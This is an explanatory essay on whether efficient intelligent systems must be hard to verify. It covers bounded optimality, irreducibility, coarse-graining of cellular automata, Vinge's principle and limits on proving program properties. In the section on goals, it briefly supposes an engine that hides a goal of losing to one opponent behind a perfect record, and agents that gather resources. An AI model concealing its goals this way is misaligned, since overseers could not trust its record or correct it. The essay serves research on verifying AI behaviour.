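# Is there a tradeoff between computational efficiency and verifiable predictability in intelligent systems?

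## What the question asks

All intelligent systems, including chess programs, language models, robots and animals, have to act with limited time, memory and energy. Some researchers hold that using these resources very efficiently makes a system hard to predict, so that nobody can establish in advance what it will do. If they are right, there is a tradeoff between computational efficiency and verifiable predictability, and people who have to vouch for a machine before it is used in a hospital or a power grid must choose between a capable machine and one whose behavior they can verify.

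In the 2023 essay *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram described an "ultimate tradeoff between capability and trainability". He argued that the more a system exploits what computation can do, the more it shows computational irreducibility, which means that no one can find the outcome of a process with substantially less work than running it. Such systems are harder to train because training relies on regularities, and irreducible processes have few. Trainability is not the same as predictability, but Wolfram drew a conclusion about prediction from the same premise in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023). He argued that no one could prove a theorem that an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic meaning of the word, and that the only systematic way to rule out surprises is to build a system that "can't make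 use of the full power of computation".

Other writers have reached similar conclusions by other routes. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that generality and certified safety "cannot be jointly maximised". Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues more cautiously that systems highly sensitive to small differences in their starting conditions may gain capacity and lose long-term predictability, and calls the application to language models illustrative, not empirical. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) starts from the premise that no one can fully predict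 or control a sufficiently expressive system, and recommends a population of competing, misaligned AIs that restrain one another.

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, Alan Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". His remark is about mistakes, not predictability. Logicians had shown that for certain logical systems no machine can sort every provable formula from every unprovable one, so a machine that never errs must sometimes give no answer. Turing suggested letting it answer anyway and occasionally be wrong, as mathematicians are. He added that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that makes no pretence at infallibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* also reads the passage this way, as a reply to people who thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem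 set human minds above machines. A machine can make mistakes and still be predictable, as a program that answers "provable" to every formula would be.

Turing came closer in another passage of the lecture, where he imagined a machine that changes its own instructions beyond recognition and perhaps still gets the results its makers wanted, but "in a much more efficient manner". The makers would have to admit that they had not foreseen its progress, and Turing felt obliged to regard such a machine as intelligent. Efficiency, intelligence and surprise occur together in this one imagined machine, but Turing gave no argument that they always must.

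### Bounded agents

A bounded agent must choose its actions with limited time, memory or energy. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian worked out what it means for such an agent to do well. Classical decision theory has a simpler ideal, a perfectly rational agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. This ideal ignores the time it takes to work out that action. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and would lose on the clock under tournament rules.

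Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for the best program instead of the best action. Their definition uses a machine M, the set L<sub>M</sub> of all programs that M can run, and a set of environments **E**, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility that program l achieves when M runs it in those environments, taking delays into account. A program l* in L<sub>M</sub> is bounded-optimal if no other program in L<sub>M</sub> has a higher average utility, that is, if V(l*, M, **E**) ≥ V(l, M, **E**) for every l in L<sub>M</sub>.

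A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold an enormous but finite number of possible programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score under tournament conditions. Nobody knows which one it is, but it exists, whereas a perfectly rational chess program for that computer may not.

This definition accounts for time through the environment, where time passes while the program runs, and for memory through the machine. It can also include energy, either as a limit on what the machine may draw or as a penalty that lowers the utility. Computational efficiency means how little of a resource a system uses to reach a given level of performance. The choice of resource matters because designers often trade one for another. For example, storing answers in a table saves time but uses more memory, while lowering a processor's clock speed saves energy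 but makes the program slower. A result about programs that save time therefore may not hold for programs that save memory or energy.

### Exact prediction, statistical prediction and property verification

"Predictable" needs the same care, and a chess engine is a good place to see why.

Exact prediction means saying in advance which action a system will take on a given input, such as which move a chess engine will play in a given position. People cannot do this unaided for a strong engine. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why, using the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could foresee Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. The same idea underlies what AI theorists call Vinge's principle. A second computer with a copy of the program could produce the move, but it would have to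 run the program to do so.

Statistical prediction means saying in advance how often a system will act in a certain way, without saying when. The engine is easy to predict this way, because its past results against players of a given strength give a decent forecast of its score over the next hundred games. Against human opponents, the forecast becomes safer as the engine improves, since it wins nearly every game. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes the same pattern for a single game, where observers become surer of the final result but less sure of the next move as an engine improves.

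Property verification means showing that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, without predicting each output. For example, suppose a chess engine has one component that lists the legal moves in a position and another that searches the list for a good one. If someone proves that the list never contains an illegal move and that the engine always plays a move from the list, then the engine will never play an illegal move in any position that can arise. The proof doesn't require any analysis of the search, which is what makes the engine strong and its moves hard to predict.

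How hard a proof is depends on the property. Proving that the engine never misses a forced win would be far harder than proving that its moves are legal, because the proof would have to deal with the search itself. Wolfram writes that even an irreducible process always has specific features that one can predict, such as that the leftmost cell of a pattern will always be black. Whether a system will do something "crazy," as he puts it, is one of the hard questions. Much of the dispute is about how many of the properties people care about are as easy to prove as the legality of a chess move.

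Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Someone who reruns the engine on a second computer can predict any single move exactly, but still not know whether the engine would blunder badly in a position nobody has tried. Nobody can predict the next ball from a lottery machine, but anyone can predict the long-run frequencies and rule out numbers that were never put in the drum.

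Yampolskiy's paper confuses exact prediction with property verification. Its proof is about exact prediction, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts of a smarter system can still beat chance. He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility". This does not follow, because a system can have provable properties even when its exact behavior is unpredictable. The engine above, for example, provably never breaks the rules, although nobody could foresee its moves.

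### Three claims that sound alike

People who defend the tradeoff tend to run together three claims:

- Some efficient systems are unpredictable.
- No single method predicts all systems.
- Every capable bounded agent must be unpredictable.

Only the last of these is the tradeoff. The other two are true, and one construction is enough to prove both.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an AI agent as a language model joined to a computer that runs whatever programs the model requests. It describes an agent called a relay, which has the computer run a harmless program p on the user's input and then, if p finishes, a dangerous program q. The relay is therefore dangerous on a given input exactly when p halts on that input, and no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will halt. If p is a universal program,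 meaning one that can imitate any other, no algorithm can predict that particular relay's behaviour on every input. There is also no single method that can tell all the safe relays from all the unsafe ones across different choices of p.

Neither result stops a designer from choosing a different p, and the relay is easy to judge if p plainly halts or plainly loops forever. The theorem shows that for every method there is some agent it fails to judge correctly. For the tradeoff to hold, every method would have to fail on every capable agent. An engineer needs to build only one capable agent, together with an argument that it is safe, and does not need a method that can judge any agent anyone might write.

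The relay also relies on unlimited running time, which no bounded agent has. When Franco and Gershenson limit the agent's context and running time, an algorithm can decide whether it is safe. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method takes exponentially long on the worst cases. That is a serious obstacle to checking agents from strangers, but it doesn't determine how long it takes to check an agent designed to be checked. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) moves too quickly from a proof that verifying safety is coNP-complete, another measure of worst-case difficulty, to the conclusion that society must either limit what AI can do or accept a risk that no one can remove.

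Gumbau Mezquita derives the tradeoff from the way general systems would change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can, in principle, check one fixed system at one moment, but holds that a truly general system would rewrite itself. If the rewriting is treated as a rule that turns each program into its successor, the question is whether a safe program will have a safe successor. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, so no algorithm can answer that question for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can keep its certificate of safety.

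The same gap appears when a system rewrites itself. A system that adopts only rewrites proven safe follows one particular rule, and that rule preserves the guarantee, provided the proofs are sound. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, a method of this type, and classes it as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. It may be one, but Rice's theorem does not establish how large the sacrifice is.

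Taken literally, the tradeoff already has a small counterexample. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that faces a series of separate decisions, each with a fixed deadline known in advance. It has several procedures for choosing an action, each with a known running time and average quality. They prove that the agent can do no better than to run the single procedure with the highest average quality among those that finish in time. That agent makes optimal use of its time, and anyone can verify that it always answers before the deadline. Picking a procedure from a ready-made list is much simpler than running a hospital ward, so this is weak evidence about the systems that worry people, but it does show that efficiency alone does not produce unpredictability. The tradeoff needs a further premise, that beyond some level of capability an agent needs irreducible computation. That premise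 is in tension with Wolfram's own view that ChatGPT does almost nothing but "quite shallow" computation and that brains specialise in shallow computation too.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for halting the race to general AI and calls AI systems, as developers now make them, unpredictable in practice and in principle. Yet it accepts that careful construction could give AI guaranteed limits on its behaviour. Its criticism is of how people build AI today, which is a much narrower claim than that all capable agents must be unpredictable.

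### Verification overhead

A single agent that is both capable and checkable would refute the absolute form of the tradeoff, which says that no agent can be both. A milder form would survive, in which making an agent checkable takes extra computation, and more of it as the agent becomes more capable. The milder form is the one that matters for most purposes.

Verification overhead is that price. It is the extra cost of making a system checkable and of checking it, as a multiple of the cost of running it unchecked. Let C be the cost per run of the cheapest agent that reaches some level of performance. Let C′ be the cost per run of a checkable agent at the same level, and let K be the cost of checking, spread over all the runs that the check covers. Then

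$$\text{verification overhead} = \frac{C' + K - C}{C}.$$

Suppose an unchecked agent uses 1 unit of computation per run, a checkable one uses 1.2, and proving the checkable agent's properties takes a million units once. Over ten million runs, the proof adds 0.1 units per run, so the total overhead is 0.3 units per run. For a single run, the overhead would be about a million units. In the absolute form of the tradeoff, the overhead is infinite for capable agents, because no checkable agent can match them with any amount of computation. An overhead that stayed at 0.3 as agents improved would be easy to accept, but if it doubled with each step up in capability, nobody would accept it for long, even if theorems showed that capable, checkable agents were possible.

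Engineers had to weigh computing time against predictability before they had working machines. In a 1947 lecture, Turing warned that users of the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he was designing, could no longer judge an answer's accuracy by common sense. They would need proved bounds on the error, and working these out might take up a serious part of the machine's time. The alternative was to repeat a job several times with random changes in the rounding and see how far the answers spread. Turing thought this left much in doubt and was "wasteful in machine time". Running a job ten times, for example, takes nine extra runs and gives only a statistical prediction of the error.

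Three kinds of evidence bear on the size of the overhead. Theorems can set upper or lower limits on it for whole classes of problems, though usually for the worst case, which may be rare in practice. Studies of brains can show whether brains that evolved under tight energy limits are noisy and hard to predict, but not whether they had to be. Engineering measurements give actual figures for processors, software and AI models, but only for existing designs.

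## Whether predicting an agent takes as much work as running it

The main argument for the absolute form of the tradeoff is a short one about speed. Suppose an agent's program p is the fastest program that computes a function f, where f(x) is the action the agent takes on input x.

1. An exact predictor of the agent is a program q that outputs f(x) for every input x.
2. So q computes f as well.
3. No program that computes f is faster than p.
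4. Therefore q is not faster than p.

The argument is valid and assumes nothing about how intelligent the agent is. It holds even when nobody can prove what the fastest running time is. "Fastest" can refer to worst-case or average time, and the conclusion holds only for whichever is meant. For example, a program with the best average time may be slow on a few inputs, and a predictor may beat it on those inputs.

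Making a program more efficient does make it harder to predict its output in less time than the program takes to run. Suppose a chess program counts to a billion before every move. Anyone who notices can remove the counting and get the move sooner. If the program did no unnecessary work, a predictor would have nothing to remove.

Whether a predictor can outrun a program is an odd measure of how predictable the program is. The fastest way to double a binary number is to write a zero after it. No predictor can do that any faster, yet the result is easy to foresee. Exact prediction never has to take more computation than running the fastest known program for the same function. Replacing a slow program with a faster one that behaves identically therefore makes its behaviour no harder to predict in absolute terms, and may make it much easier. The replacement does increase the computation needed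 for prediction *relative to* that needed to run the agent, but this ratio never has to exceed 1. If an efficient agent takes a lot of computation to predict, this is because its function takes a lot of computation to evaluate.

The argument doesn't cover every bounded-optimal agent. Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality in terms of utility, and an agent with a fixed deadline gains no utility by answering early. Its program can therefore be bounded-optimal and still do a lot of unnecessary computation that a predictor could skip.

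### What the argument leaves open

An operator who knows an agent's input an hour in advance can run an equally fast copy and have the answer nearly an hour early, though the copy does as much work as the agent. But an agent's later inputs usually depend on how the world responds to its earlier actions, so the operator may have to simulate part of the world too.

More hardware also helps the predictor. The argument compares programs on one machine, but a processor ten times as fast runs the same steps in a tenth of the time. A machine with more memory can also hold programs that the agent's machine cannot, such as a huge table of stored answers. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain works and shows the person their decision before they have made it.

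Step 2 fails for a predictor that is right on only 99 inputs out of 100, or that answers only on the inputs that actually come up, because such a predictor doesn't compute f on every input. In Lloyd's example, he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe for years. He would study the menu at length, feel that anything was possible, and order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he was going to order, without having a model of his brain.

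Finally, someone may want to know only one property of the action, as with most questions about safety. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes some work, but whether the product is even depends only on their last digits. The optimality argument sets no lower limit on the work needed to answer such questions.

### Lloyd's diagonal argument

Lloyd also sketched a proof about programs that predict *all* agents. It adapts a method that Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965.

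A "decider" is a program that takes a description k of a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. Suppose we number all possible deciders and give each a time limit T, which may grow with the length of the input. A decider that hasn't answered by the limit counts as answering no. Now suppose there is a general predictor f that always finishes within time T. For any decider number d and any question k, f(d, k) is the answer that decider d gives to k under the time limit.

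One can build a contrarian decider g from f. On input k, g uses f to find out what decider number k would answer to question k, then gives the opposite answer. Flipping the answer adds only a few steps, which this sketch ignores, so g also finishes within T. It is therefore on the list of deciders and has a number, which can also be called g. When g is given its own number as the question, its answer is the opposite of f(g, g). But f(g, g) is supposed to predict that answer correctly. This is a contradiction, so no general predictor always finishes within T.

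Hartmanis and Stearns also showed that on the order of T² steps are enough. If the limit T is a million steps, a general predictor must sometimes take more than a million, but a constant multiple of a trillion is always enough.

The contradiction arises only because the predictor must be general, meaning that it must correctly predict every decider anyone could write, including one that contains the predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts. The proof shows that each predictor fails on some decider, but it does not produce a single decider on which every predictor fails. Anyone can easily predict g by running f and flipping the answer. Franco and Gershenson's result about relays has the same limit.

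The word "sometimes" also weakens the theorem, since a single late prediction among billions would satisfy it. Lloyd goes on to write that anyone who wishes to predict our decisions must put in, "on average", at least as much effort as we do, but a worst-case result can't support a claim about averages.

The theorem restricts self-prediction more than prediction by an outside observer. Lloyd applies the same construction to a decider that can simulate any decider, including itself, and concludes that it cannot answer every question about its own future decisions within its own time limit. He uses this to explain why people feel free. He also accepts that a neuroscientist monitoring someone's brain might predict a decision before that person knows it, and people who certify machines are likewise outside observers.

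Contrarians also exist outside proofs. For example, a poker player who learns what an opponent expects has a reason to do something else. A forecaster can often prevent this by keeping the forecast secret, but not if the player can run the forecaster's program.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's claim is bolder than Lloyd's because it is about particular systems. His main examples are cellular automata, which consist of a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule specifies the new colour for each colouring, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

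Wolfram sorted these "elementary" rules into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns, and class 3 rules produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules mix order and disorder, often with small structures that travel and collide.

In the first two classes, a simple formula can give the result without running the system. Wolfram suspects that most of the other rules have no such shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science*, he writes that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself goes through, so a prediction may take slightly fewer steps.

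The claim rests on Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, according to which almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If that is right, a scientist's brain or computer is no more sophisticated than the system it studies, so it has no general way to predict the system with less computation than the system itself uses.

The principle is a conjecture. Mathematicians have proved only a handful of automata to be universal, meaning able to carry out any computation given the right starting row, and rule 110 is the best-known case. Universality also doesn't imply irreducibility, because a system that can compute anything may still compute some things inefficiently. A laptop is universal, for example, but it can run a wasteful program when a faster method would give the same result.

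*Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) uses an example to show how much waste a program can contain. One bacterium divides in two, each of the two divides again, and so on, and none die. The problem is to find how many there are after n generations.

| Method | Steps for n generations | Steps for 32 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Add one for every bacterium present | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 | 4,294,967,295 |
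| Double the total in each generation | n | 32 |
| Compute 2<sup>n</sup> by repeated squaring | about log<sub>2</sub> n | 5 |

Failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Five multiplications are enough to predict the result in the bacteria example, but somebody who knew only the first method, which follows the bacteria division by division, might think that the process was irreducible.

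Tabatabaei Ghomi then assumes, for the sake of argument, that Wolfram's conjecture is true and asks how much unpredictability would follow. The answer depends on what irreducibility means, since Wolfram never defined the term precisely.

One reading of the claim that predicting a system takes as much work as running it ties the claim to the halting problem. No single algorithm can determine, for every starting row, whether a computation in the cellular automaton rule 110 will ever halt. But many algorithms may each give the right answer for a broad set of starting rows, so this result rules out only an algorithm that works for every row.

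On another reading, a process is irreducible if its running time grows as slowly as possible as the problem gets larger. This definition distinguishes between methods only when the problem is very large. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives a clumsy version of the doubling method that does a great deal of extra work, though its running time still grows in proportion to n. Up to about ten generations, counting the bacteria one by one is faster than using this version.

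Irreducibility might also mean that prediction is NP-hard, roughly that nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the problem grows. The usual example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Approximate methods find good routes quickly, and specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of towns. The claim that a computer made of all the atoms in the universe would need 10<sup>62</sup> centuries for 100 towns assumes that it tries essentially every route.

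Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only if predictions must cover all cases, extend over infinite time, or be maximally precise. No successful science meets such standards. Weather forecasters, for example, use the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened, with 0 as the best score and 2 as the worst. Over ten rainy days, a forecaster who calls six correctly with 60% confidence in each call scores 0.48, while one who makes the same calls with 90% confidence scores 0.66. Both can predict the weather to some degree, but the first does it better.

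*Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) defends the older view that irreducible behaviour cannot be predicted without simulating it. Much of the disagreement between Zwirn and Tabatabaei Ghomi comes from using "prediction" for two different tasks. Zwirn's claim is plausible for exact prediction of every step, but Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that people usually want less than that.

Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument doesn't fully answer worries about safety, though. Scientists can accept a theory that fails in rare cases, but a certifier sometimes can't, because one failure may be a disaster or an attacker may be looking for it. Some outputs also have no useful approximation. For instance, cryptographers design pseudorandom functions so that nobody without the key can guess their outputs better than chance. A certifier needs a statement that is less detailed than an exact prediction but still holds in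 every case.

### Coarse-graining

Two physicists found statements of exactly this kind for most of Wolfram's own automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, as if looking at the row from further away. A function P determines which colour each block pattern gets. The aim is to find a simpler rule B that the blurred picture follows when the original rule A runs underneath. For every starting row a,

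$$P(A^N(a)) = B(P(a)).$$

Running the original for N steps and then blurring gives the same result as blurring first and running the coarse rule, B, for one step. Anyone who cares only about the blurred picture can therefore run B instead of the original.

The equation must hold for every starting row, so a coarse-graining is a theorem about the original system, however much detail it leaves out.

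Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including members of all four classes. Their best example is rule 146, whose behavior looks random. They replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which was black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, in which black regions shrink steadily from both ends. So we can predict without simulating rule 146 that if the longest run of all-black blocks in the starting row is ten blocks, none will be left after fifteen steps, whatever the other cells look like.

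Changing a small segment of the first row of rule 146 can have effects on the fine pattern that spread without limit in space and time, much as in a chaotic system. But if the change doesn't affect the blurred first row, it doesn't affect any later blurred row either.

Rule 110, which mathematicians have proved universal, coarse-grains to rule 0, under which every cell turns white at once and stays white. This works because the pattern 01010 can appear in rule 110's starting row but never afterwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this coarse-graining trivial, and as physics it is, but "this pattern never occurs after the first step" has the form of a safety property. One can therefore prove that a system will never do a particular thing, even when it can perform any computation and there is no general method for predicting its long-run behaviour.

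In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for richer cases. One was a universal automaton with fourteen colours, designed by Albert and Culik, whose rule leaves some entries open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled those entries so that the cell stays unchanged, the automaton coarse-grained to a four-colour rule under which nothing ever changes. The coarse-grained version captures three kinds of persistent structure but none of the complicated activity around them. They also coarse-grained a simple model of cars on a one-lane road into empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

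Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain sixteen rules: 30, 45, 106, 154 and their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Rule 154 belongs to the orderly class 2, so a rule can be hard to coarse-grain without looking complicated. They suspect that they failed only because they lacked computing power, and their numerical experiments suggest that almost all automata have a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. They have not proved this, and part of the evidence concerns trivial coarse-grainings, in which some pattern never occurs.

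Finding the coarse-graining also takes work. With blocks of N cells there are 2 to the power 2<sup>N</sup> ways to assign the two colours, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> for blocks of seven. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a search program that drops unworkable assignments early and covered every block size up to seven on an ordinary laptop. The search found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five or six cells and none with seven, and the same sixteen rules still had no known coarse-graining. The work grew about tenfold with each extra cell in the block. It is part of K, the checking term in the verification overhead, and may be large.

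Which coarse description to look for depends on the question. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) derives it from the prediction task by treating two detailed states as the same if they lead to the same predictions about the quantity of interest. A certifier, for example, might want to predict whether a robot's arm ever leaves its cage, and might then be able to ignore nearly everything else about the robot's state.

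A good choice of variables makes some questions about a system easy to answer, but whether those include the questions that matter depends on the system. Air molecules move chaotically, for example, while the gas as a whole obeys the simple law pV = nRT. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives this example and attributes irreducibility to our failure to find the right variables. That claim is too strong, because some questions about rule 110 are undecidable whatever variables we choose.

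These results also don't automatically transfer to AI agents. *Governing the Rule Space* (2026), which applies the same ideas to the regulation of quantum technologies, warns that nobody has shown that a legal system is an automaton or that regulatory systems are irreducible. Similar caution applies to language models. The automata show that an irreducible system can still have provable properties, but they don't show that the useful properties of a given agent are provable.

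### Whether a predictor must contain the agent

Exact prediction also raises the question of what the predictor must contain. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) illustrates this with John, an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose scientists scan John and his apartment in the evening, simulate both on a computer locked in a safe, and correctly predict the omelette. Did the simulation have to include something that corresponds to his memory of his wife?

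Krumm and Müller conjecture that predicting an agent typically takes as much work as running it. They propose that a universal computer can reproduce the outputs of most programs only through some form of step-by-step simulation, however much time it has, and they call this computational sourcehood. Unlike irreducibility, which rules out only fast predictors, sourcehood would also rule out slow predictors that don't simulate the program.

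They could not prove the conjecture and had trouble even stating it. The universal machines in textbooks go through every step of the program they simulate, but a designer could make one that detects certain programs that compute an enormous prime number and then throw it away, and that skips the computation. A machine could also encrypt its record of the simulated program, so that no simple procedure could find the program's state in it. Allowing more powerful procedures doesn't help, because they could do the simulating themselves, and then even a machine that only counts upwards would qualify as a simulation of every program.

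If some version of the conjecture is true, predicting a typical agent exactly amounts to running a copy of it. An engineer can run the copy in a sealed test environment and see what it does on each input. But this is ordinary testing, and it wouldn't explain why the agent acts as it does.

### Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

Vinge's principle concerns skill rather than speed. It holds that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one where perfect play is out of reach. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected his attempt at a story about a human with amplified intelligence and told him that nobody could write it.

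A perfect predictor of an agent would be as good as the agent. This is the reasoning already given for Deep Blue, and it has the same form as the argument about the fastest program.

In noughts and crosses, many people know a perfect strategy, so no machine can surprise them by playing better. In chess, even a beginner can foresee that an engine will recapture during a queen exchange. But someone can predict most of a strong player's moves and still lose, because the few they didn't expect may decide the game.

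Vingean uncertainty is being unsure of an agent's moves but confident of the outcome. This can seem paradoxical, because the outcome is just the result of the moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and that a second player picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any single position, you assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but you expect Deep Blue to win the game and the random player to lose.

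When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it found something you missed, whereas you would suspect a blunder if the random player made such a move.

So the confidence in the outcome comes from knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead towards a win, and that it is good at choosing them, rather than from forecasting single moves. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out every move instead, but everybody else has to rely on this kind of knowledge.

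### Approving an agent without foreseeing its acts

The same knowledge lets a designer approve a machine that is better than the designer at its task. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky uses the title term for reasoning about an agent, often one's own successor, whose exact future actions one can't predict. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know which moves it would play against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and concluded from this that it was trying to win.

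In the formal theory, a designer may mention the successor's actions only "inside of quantifiers", in general statements that name no particular action. A designer who could foresee everything would reason that the successor will do b and that b is safe, but one who can't would have to prove something like "for every action b, if the successor does b, then b is safe". A designer might get this proof by building the successor to act only when it has proved the action safe, though the designer must then trust the successor's proofs. Proving such a general statement is property verification, and the proof that a chess engine never makes an illegal move has the same form.

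Much of the comfort in Vingean uncertainty depends on knowing what the agent is trying to do. Suppose that an engine is trying either to win or to lose, and that you give probability q to its trying to win. Let s be the chance that it achieves whatever it is trying to achieve, and ignore draws. Then your forecast that it will win should be

$$P(\text{win}) = qs + (1-q)(1-s).$$

If there is a 90% chance that an engine is trying to win (q = 0.9) and a 10% chance that it is trying to lose, an engine that achieves its goal half the time has a 50% chance of winning. That chance rises to 74% if it achieves its goal 80% of the time, and to 90% if it always does. More skill can't raise the chance past 90%, because the only remaining risk is that the engine has the wrong goal. With q = 0.5, the chance of winning is 50% at any level of skill. Real agents might have goals that are unrelated to yours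 rather than opposed to them, which would change the numbers, but doubt about the goal would still limit how confident a forecast could be.

A long record of wins can raise q if the two goals would have led to different results in the games already played. But an engine that plays to win against everyone except one opponent will have a perfect record until it meets that opponent.

Some predictions about an agent don't require knowing its goal. If explorers found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. Similarly, we can expect a capable agent to gather resources that are useful for many goals, but this prediction won't reassure people who don't know what the agent will use those resources for.

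Guarantees that do not depend on the goal also still hold. An engine proven to play only legal moves will do so even if it is secretly trying to lose. The belief that it is trying to win needs other support. Deep Blue's programmers could base that belief on how they had designed the search. Developers who train a neural network do not write down its goals, so they have to use tests or examine the network's internals to find out what it has learned to pursue.

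## What can be proved about the fastest programs

A guarantee that holds regardless of an agent's goals has to come from a proof about its program. The best-known limit on such proofs is Rice's theorem: no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some computable functions have and others don't.

One such property is never outputting a number above 100. The proof works like Franco and Gershenson's relay. A program that runs another program, m, and then outputs 101 breaks the limit exactly when m halts.

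The theorem applies only to what programs compute, not to how they are written. For example, Gumbau Mezquita notes that an algorithm can easily tell whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

### A capped program

Take any program p that outputs whole numbers, however hard it is to predict. Write a new program that runs p, takes its result y, and outputs the smaller of y and 100. The proof that the new program never outputs more than 100 takes one line:

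$$\min(y, 100) \le 100 \quad \text{for every } y.$$

The proof doesn't depend on p, and the cap adds one comparison per run. If p never finishes, the new program outputs nothing and still obeys the limit. Rice's theorem rules out a method for deciding whether any given program obeys the limit, but people can still write programs that provably do.

Suppose p never outputs more than 100, but nobody can prove it. The capped program then gives the same output as p on every input, yet there is a one-line proof that its output stays within 100 and no such proof for p. Whether a proof exists can therefore depend on how a program is written as well as on what it does.

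If p sets the hourly dose for an infusion pump, a cap of 100 rules out any larger dose, but it doesn't protect a patient who needed 80 and got 5, or one who can tolerate only 30. It also prevents the pump from giving the right dose when that dose is 150. The same method works for any rule that a program can check on each output with little computation, provided there is a safe output to fall back on. A pump can sound an alarm and stop, but often there is no safe output. An aircraft's autopilot, for example, can't stop the aircraft in mid-air.

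### Fast programs without a proof of speed

Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft constructed a machine that takes exactly n² steps on inputs of length n, although a chosen formal system contains no proof that it takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup>. For n = 100, n² is ten thousand and 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. *Provable Conditions in Computational Complexity Theory* (Sachse-Åkerlind, 1983) surveys this result and several like it.

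A formal system here is a fixed set of axioms and rules, such as the usual axioms of set theory, whose proofs a computer can check. Call it S, and assume that it is sound, meaning that it proves nothing false about programs. One way to build such a machine M is this:

1. On an input of length n, M spends far fewer than n² steps going through the proofs in S. It looks for a proof that M takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps on all inputs of five or more symbols. (For some shorter inputs, n² is not below 2<sup>n</sup>.)
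2. If it has found no such proof, M idles until it has taken n² steps and stops.
3. If it has found one, M idles until it has taken 2<sup>n</sup> steps and stops.

M has to refer to its own program, which a standard theorem of Kleene's allows.

If S contained the proof, M would find it on a long enough input and take 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, it contains no such proof, so M never reaches step 3 and always takes n² steps.

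Deleting the search from M leaves a machine that idles for n² steps and stops. This machine does the same thing as M, and the proof that it is fast is trivial.

*Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (Case and Ralston, 2016) shows that for every program p there is a program q that gives the same outputs and is only slightly longer and slower, although S cannot prove that the two are equivalent. If p halts on infinitely many inputs, q can return p's answer on each input x, adding 1 only if an x-step search finds a proof that q and p are equivalent, which never happens.

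As Case and Ralston stress, q is easy to understand. Anyone who trusts S can see that the search always fails. This reasoning can't be carried out within S, however, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem S cannot prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness. A certifier who adds the soundness of S as an axiom can prove that q is equivalent to p and that M is fast. This requires little extra trust, since anyone who relies on proofs in S already believes that S is sound. But the enlarged system has spoiled programs of its own.

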